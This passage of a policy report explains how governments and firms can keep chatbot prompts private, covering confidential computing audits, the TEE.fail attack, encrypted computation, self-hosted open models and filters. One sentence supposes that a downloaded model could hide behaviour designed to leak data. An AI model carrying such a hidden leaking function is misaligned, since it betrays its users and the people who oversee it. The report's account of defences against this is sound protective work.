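1. Apple calculates a digital fingerprint of each version of the server software and publishes it in a log. Nobody can remove an entry without others noticing.
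2. When a server starts, its security chip takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that should never leave the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The user's phone checks the attestations of several servers against the public log. It refuses to send the prompt to a server that fails the check.
4. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only the approved servers can read it. Apple's other machines pass it along without being able to open it.
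5. The server decrypts the prompt, computes the answer, sends it back encrypted and deletes the prompt. Its software has no remote login for engineers and no general-purpose logging.

Apple also tries not to learn who sent a request. An outside company relays the request, which hides the phone's network address from Apple, and a single-use token proves the request is valid without identifying the user.

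Researchers can check much of this, unlike an ordinary promise of zero retention. Apple has committed to publishing each version of the software within 90 days of logging it, and researchers can compare the published software's fingerprint with the log. A harmful version could run for weeks before anyone could study it, but Apple could not secretly erase the evidence.

A chatbot for the general public now works in a similar way. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* describes Meta's Incognito Chat, announced on 13 May 2026, which lets people talk privately to Meta's assistant in WhatsApp. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*, Meta's engineers, logging systems and commercial systems cannot access the contents of these chats.

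Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, explains the underlying system, which uses AMD processors and Nvidia AI chips. Fastly supplies some of the encryption keys, and Cloudflare keeps the public log of approved software. Splitting the work makes it harder for Meta to cheat alone, but all five companies are American, so the split is much weaker protection against the US government.

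Confidential computing is fast enough for everyday use. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%.

### What auditors and attackers found

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine its system before launch. The twelve-week review found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of these. In one case, the server loaded a settings file after taking the software's fingerprint, so a dishonest employee could have used the file to add code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid.

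Another flaw was that attestations never expired. Someone who broke into one protected server once could have saved its attestation and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and collected messages from users whose phones trusted it. Meta fixed both flaws. In all, it fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones unfixed.

Physical access to the hardware makes attacks easier. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that breaks the protections of Intel and AMD processors. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that the attacker must place a small device between a memory chip and its slot and control the core of the machine's operating system. The attack takes about three minutes. SecurityWeek reports that keys stolen this way can also defeat Nvidia's protection, so that an AI model runs unprotected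 while appearing secure. SC Media adds that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

Rescorla notes that most commercial attestation systems cannot resist someone with physical access to the machine. Most criminals could not get that access, but a state can send officers to a data centre on its own territory or order the operator to let them in. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against the host state, which is often the one a foreign user worries about.

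Apple's design makes it hard to target a particular person's prompts. Apple does not know who sent a request, so it cannot easily route a chosen official's prompts to a compromised server. An attacker would have to compromise many servers to have a good chance of catching one person's prompts, and someone would probably notice tampering on that scale.

In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel and Nvidia chips, the kind that TEE.fail broke. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the most sensitive parts need attestations from at least two independent manufacturers, and that Apple keeps a permanent list of approved machines. Keys stolen from a machine not on the list should therefore be useless. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that the companies have not disclosed which of Google's cloud regions are involved, so a user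 cannot tell which country hosts the server.

A state could also order the company to change its software. If Apple changed the server software, the new fingerprint would appear in the public log. A changed phone app might be harder to spot, and it could copy the prompt before encrypting it. In early 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users.

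heise online's *Writing Help* reports that both Trail of Bits and a second auditor, NCC Group, concluded that the security of Meta's system still depends on trust. Users have to trust the chip makers, the company that wrote the app and the data centre's guards. That is still far better than an ordinary chatbot, where one engineer with the right password may be able to read the log.

### Computing on encrypted text

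Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server. The user's device encrypts the prompt, the server calculates an encrypted answer without decrypting anything, and only the user can read the result. The security depends on mathematics, so tampering with the server's memory would reveal nothing useful.

Computing on encrypted prompts is far too slow for chatbots. *THOR* (2024), by Jungho Moon and colleagues, reports that processing 128 word fragments with BERT, a small language model from 2018, took about ten minutes on one graphics chip. A related method divides the prompt among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. *PUMA* (2023), by Ye Dong and colleagues, used three such servers to run Meta's Llama 7B and reports about five minutes per word fragment. At that speed, an answer of 300 fragments would take 25 hours.

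Researchers have since made these methods faster, but they are still too slow for conversation with a large model. They already work for small tasks. Apple, for example, uses homomorphic encryption to match a landmark in a user's photo against a database without seeing the photo.

### Running an open model at home

A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send prompts to a foreign provider. The main safeguard is to disconnect those machines from the internet, and the ministry can check for itself that no data leaves them.

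The cost depends on the model. Rescorla notes that the cheapest ones run on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which fill about 670 gigabytes of memory and need a server with several high-end AI chips. Suppose the invented ministry buys two such servers for $400,000 each, uses them for four years and spends another $400,000 a year on staff and electricity. It would pay $600,000 a year, which is about 8 cents a prompt, or $600 an employee. A commercial subscription at $25 a month would cost half as much. The estimate covers ordinary chat, and agents would need more computing power.

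A small office could avoid employing its own specialists by renting servers from a domestic cloud company. The company could read the prompts unless it used confidential computing, so the office would need to check who owned the company.

The best open models are good enough for most office work but have usually trailed the best closed ones, by six months to a year according to Rescorla. By mid-2026, however, two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, matched the leaders on some tasks.

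Some risks remain even on the ministry's own machines. The ministry can test a downloaded model, but nobody can read its weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. A model designed to leak data would need an outside connection, such as an agent's web browser, so blocking those connections protects against this too. The ministry also becomes responsible for the log. If it never deletes anything, after two years the log will hold 14.6 million prompts that a hacker or a dishonest employee could find.

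### Removing names and hiding the sender

Some organisations put a filter between their staff and the chatbot. The filter replaces a name such as "Anna Novak" with "Person 1" before sending the prompt, then restores the name in the answer. This works well for details with a fixed form, such as account numbers and many passwords and access keys. Employers can see exactly what the filter removes, so they do not have to rely on the provider.

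Filters are much worse at hiding what a prompt is about. Removing the names from a draft sanctions announcement doesn't hide that it is one. Filters also miss the small clues from which models infer a person's age, gender or country, and they can fail on languages other than English. Zaman and Garimella ran their name-detection software only on English messages because other languages would have caused errors.

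Pooling hides who sent a prompt, but not its content. The ministry's 1,000 employees could share one account through a gateway, so that the provider saw 20,000 prompts a day from a single customer. An intelligence service would then have a harder job, because it could no longer go straight to the accounts of the employees who interest it most.

If a pool contains only one ministry, the provider can still identify that ministry. A larger pool with schools and hospitals would hide more, but its operator could read everything and would be an attractive target for hackers. Users can also weaken this protection by mentioning their job or by continuing one long conversation, which links their prompts together.

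Automatic systems for hiding users' identities have weaknesses too. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists two ways Meta's system could have identified people when it changed its encryption keys. In general, a server could identify a user by giving them a different key from everyone else.

### Approved tools for officials

Officials will follow these rules only if they have a permitted tool that does what they need. A government can provide one without running an open model. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral on infrastructure under French control.

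The American arrangement would be harder for a small country to copy, because the developer of a closed model has to agree to it. A foreign customer would also depend on that developer for updates. The French arrangement needs a capable domestic company, which few countries have.

Exceptions can undo the benefit, as they did at DHS, so a ministry should record why staff request them. If many employees want to upload long documents or write code, the ministry can add those features. This will probably improve security more than another warning would.

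### Which control closes which route

In the table, "legal demand" means a demand to a foreign provider for old chats, and "live collection" means copying new chats at the provider.

| Control | Legal demand | Live collection | Breach | Training leakage | Traffic analysis | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day deletion | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No |
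| Zero data retention | Mostly closes | No effect | Mostly closes | Mostly closes | No effect | Can catch some violations |
| Training opt-out | Usually no effect | No effect | Little effect | Closes for later chats | No effect | Hardly |
| Data residency | Little effect if the provider is foreign | Little effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Partly |
| Customer-held keys | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Customer can check key use |
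| Confidential computing | Mostly closes | Reduces | Mostly closes | Mostly closes | No effect without added filler | Largely |
| Encrypted computation (too slow for chatbots) | Closes | Closes | Closes | Closes | Little effect | Yes |
| Open model on own machines | Closes | Closes | Moves the risk to the owner | Closes | Mostly closes | Owner can check |
| Name filter | Reduces slightly | Reduces slightly | Reduces slightly | Reduces slightly | No effect | User can check |
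| Shared account | Hides the person | Hides the person | Hides the person | Hides the person | Reduces | Partly |

### What to use

An ordinary user cannot buy most of these protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. The user can still turn off training, delete old chats and avoid connecting a mailbox to an agent that doesn't need it. For questions about health, debts or a failing marriage, a sealed service such as Incognito Chat or Confer, a chatbot from the founder of the messaging app Signal, is safer than an ordinary account. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation, Confer encrypts conversations with a key kept on the user's device, and experts can check its server code. A small model run on a laptop is safer still, though its answers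 may not be good enough.

A defence contractor should ban personal accounts for work and buy a business service with zero data retention in the contract. It should then check that the promise covers the particular model, the features its engineers use and any cloud company in between. A filter should remove passwords and access keys from every prompt. The contractor can also plant a few fake passwords in its prompts, as Dragos did, so that an attempt to use one would warn it that someone had read them. It should use an open model that it runs itself for designs that a foreign state would pay to steal, and its suppliers should follow the same rule.

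A ministry should sort its work by how much harm a leak would do. Negotiating positions, personnel files and security plans should go only to a model on machines that the ministry or a trusted domestic company controls. For routine work it can use a foreign model through a shared gateway, with zero data retention and, where available, confidential computing. It should delete its own logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Diplomats abroad also need the approved tool on their phones, with filler added to its traffic. Without the tool, they will probably use whatever chatbot is already there.
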